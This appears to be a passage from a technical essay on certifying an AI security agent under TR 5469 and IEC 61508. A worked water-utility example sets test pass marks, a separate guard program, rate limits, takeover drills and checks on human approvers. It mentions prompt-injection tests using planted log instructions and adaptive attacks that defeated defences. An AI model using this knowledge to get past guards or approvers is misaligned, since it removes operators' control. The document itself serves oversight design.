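Random sampling gives poor evidence about rare but serious errors. If 1% of alerts concern control-room computers, a random test of 3,000 alerts includes only about 30 of them. Even if the system gets all of them right, that shows only that its error rate on such alerts is below about 10%. TR 5469 therefore suggests including rare, high-impact events in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. Testers then have to report results for each kind of case separately or correct the average for the extra rare cases.

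**Adaptive attack.** The 3/n rule does not apply to an attacker who changes tactics until something works. TR 5469 describes two defences against adversarial examples, MagNet and Defense-GAN, that later failed in some scenarios. A standard should therefore state how much the testers know about the system, what access they have and how long they may try. If they fail to break the system, the operator knows only that they could not do it within those limits.

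**Abstention.** A standard would need to limit both how often a system acts on cases it should pass to a person and how often it passes on cases it could handle. With only the first limit, a system could comply by passing on every case. A model's stated confidence is not a sufficient trigger for abstention, because classifiers often give wrong answers confidently. Missing logs, unknown software and repeated runs that disagree are triggers that are easier to check.

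**Retesting.** A partial retest is risky for a learned model. Engineers usually design safety measures in conventional software to work separately, so that they can test each one. In a neural network, however, data added to fix one weakness can affect what the network learned about another, and TR 5469 treats this as a basic problem for verification. For an agent, a change in the instructions, the tools or the log format should also count as a change to the system.

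### A sample specification for a water utility

Suppose a water utility has 800 office computers and four control-room computers, and operators can run the pumps from any of the four. An AI agent investigates about 200 security alerts a day and can isolate a computer by sending a block request to the network equipment. The agent has no connection to the relief valves that protect the mains from bursting.

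The utility first has to decide what the agent may do in the control room. Tests show that if operators lose all four computers at the wrong moment, the pressure can reach the relief valves' limit in 12 minutes. To avoid that, the time to regain control must be shorter:

time to notice + time to stop the agent + time to reconnect < 12 minutes

In drills, these steps take 2, 1 and 10 minutes, or 13 in total, so the utility cannot rely on its staff to correct a mistake in time. Human approval would make the mistake less likely but not shorten the recovery. The utility therefore adds a rule that at least two control-room computers must always stay connected.

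| Subject | Requirement and pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The computer is on the utility's inventory and the last 30 minutes of its logs are complete; the agent passes on every one of 300 test alerts that break either condition | The agent only advises |
| Authority | The agent may isolate up to five office computers an hour on its own; a control-room computer needs the duty operator's approval; it may never block a pump controller | Staff revoke its credentials |
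| Guard | A separate program enforces those limits and keeps two control-room computers connected; it blocks all of 3,000 forbidden requests | The agent loses the power to isolate |
| Wrongful isolation | None in 3,000 harmless alerts about office computers | The agent only advises |
| Missed attacks | At most 8 in 300 varied attacks | Analysts review every alert |
| Consistency | The same decision in all ten runs for at least 95% of 500 stored alerts | Analysts handle the unstable types |
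| Robustness | No wrongful isolation in 300 alerts with each of these: missing logs, wrong clocks and planted instructions; testers who know the design get two weeks to defeat the guard and fail | The utility repairs the fault and repeats the test |
| Abstention | The agent passes on at least 95% of 300 unfamiliar cases and at most 20% of routine ones | The agent only advises |
| Takeover | Staff stop the agent within 1 minute and reconnect a computer within 10, in a drill every three months | The agent only advises until a drill succeeds |
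| Changes | After any change to the model, instructions or tools, the agent only advises until it has passed every test again | Staff restore the old version |
| Records | Every three months, an outsider reconstructs 20 random decisions within a day; the utility keeps logs for 12 months | The agent only advises |
| Explanations | Every factual claim in a report links to a log entry; approvers reject 29 planted errors in a row | Control-room isolation becomes a manual task |
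| Incidents | The utility tells the supplier about every wrongful isolation within 24 hours, and the regulator if it affects the control room; it counts each blocked request as a near-miss | The utility's directors review the agent's authority |

The agent handles about 73,000 alerts a year, so a wrongful-isolation rate just under the pass mark of 1 in 1,000 would mean up to 73 mistakes a year, or a little more than one a week. That is tolerable for laptops that staff can reconnect in ten minutes. Meeting the other pass mark, at most 8 misses in 300 attacks, would show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 5% of attacks like those in the test. Alerts that do not lead to isolation stay in the analysts' queue, so analysts may still catch an attack that the agent misses.

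The limit of five an hour applies whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour. If someone planted instructions in the logs, or a new model version behaved strangely, the damage would grow slowly enough for staff to notice. However, a fast-spreading infection could reach 50 computers in an hour. The duty manager can therefore raise the limit for an hour at a time, through a system the agent cannot access.

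The guard also gives the utility a better argument for level D under TR 5469, because it keeps two computers connected at all times. If the agent could disconnect the whole control room, it could increase the demands on the relief valves. That suggests level C, where a class III model would have no accepted route to approval. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar guard for cars, with formally specified checks. The water utility's guard would still miss dangers outside its limits, such as a broken screen on one of the two connected computers.

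### Would strict requirements slow defenders down?

Attackers don't need anyone's approval, so a defender who has to wait for it starts at a disadvantage. The answer depends on the action. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, D the extra damage an attacker does while the agent waits for approval, and W the damage from isolating a healthy computer. Acting at once is better on average if:

q × D > (1 − q) × W

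Suppose an alert has a 30% chance of being real, and waiting for approval to isolate the computer would cause $20,000 in damage if it is. The expected loss from waiting is $6,000. If wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $100, the expected loss from acting is $70, so the agent should act. It should act even if only 1% of such alerts are real, because the expected loss is then $200 from waiting and $99 from acting. If wrongly isolating a control-room computer costs $500,000, the expected loss from acting at 30% is $350,000, so the agent should wait. A good standard would therefore let the agent isolate most of the utility's computers within seconds, rather than require approval for every isolation.

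Retesting causes another delay, and the objection to delay is stronger here because an outdated detector may do more harm than a new one that hasn't been fully tested. The tests themselves are fairly quick to run, though. At the 12.7 seconds and 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues measured for AIDA, 3,000 cases would take less than 11 hours and cost about $330.

Preparing the cases costs much more. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check the correct answer for each, 3,000 cases take 500 hours, which a small utility may not be able to afford. Utilities could share a collection, but developers might train their models on it, and any flaw in it would affect every utility's tests. Both problems would be smaller if the collection's owners kept it secret and each utility added a few hundred cases from its own network. For urgent updates, a utility could let the new version advise analysts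 while the old one keeps its authority to act, then switch once the tests are complete.

### When human approval is only nominal

Human approval can be a formality because people often give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees, as Nguyen and colleagues found in their drone experiment. TR 5469 also warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who takes over from a self-driving car that seems too cautious, not knowing that the road is icy.

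A standard should not count human approval as a safeguard without evidence that it works. IEC 61508 gives little help, because BSI's draft scope accepts that a person can be part of a safety system but does not consider human factors in detail. The operator can test an approver as it would any other component, by planting bad proposals among the real ones and making sure that they can't take effect. An approver who rejects a share c of bad proposals reduces the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − c). Catching 40% of them reduces it by a factor of only 1.7. To reach a factor of 10, where SIL 1 begins, the approver has to catch 90%.

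Approvers can show that they catch more than 90% of errors by rejecting 29 planted errors in a row, since someone who caught only 90% would do so less than 5% of the time. They must also accept most sound proposals, because otherwise a person who rejected everything would pass. Planting errors regularly also gives approvers a reason to keep checking. If they still fail the test, the operator should reduce the number of requests or stop letting the agent take that action. Adding a second approver who sees the same misleading report might help very little, because both could make the same mistake.

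### Keeping pass marks up to date

AI models change within months, while the second and third editions of IEC 61508 are at least 16 years apart. A pass mark based on what the best model could do in 2026 would soon be too easy. The standard should base its pass marks on how much harm the operator can accept. Whichever model is used, wrongly isolating a control-room computer is equally dangerous, and the pressure in the mains takes 12 minutes to reach the limit.

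The committee could put the quantities and test methods in the main standard and the pass marks in a separate annex that it reviews every year. TR 5469 already allows for progress, because its class III depends on which assurance methods exist at the time. If researchers found a way to verify one kind of neural network, that technology could move to class II without any change to the usage levels.

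The test cases will become outdated sooner than the thresholds. An agent that catches 292 out of 300 attacks from 2024 may miss many from 2026. Each year, the testers would need to replace some cases with recent attacks and near-misses, and keep some old ones to check that the agent had not lost its earlier abilities. An approval should also expire after a fixed period, such as 12 months, even if nobody has changed the agent, because the attackers and the network will have changed.
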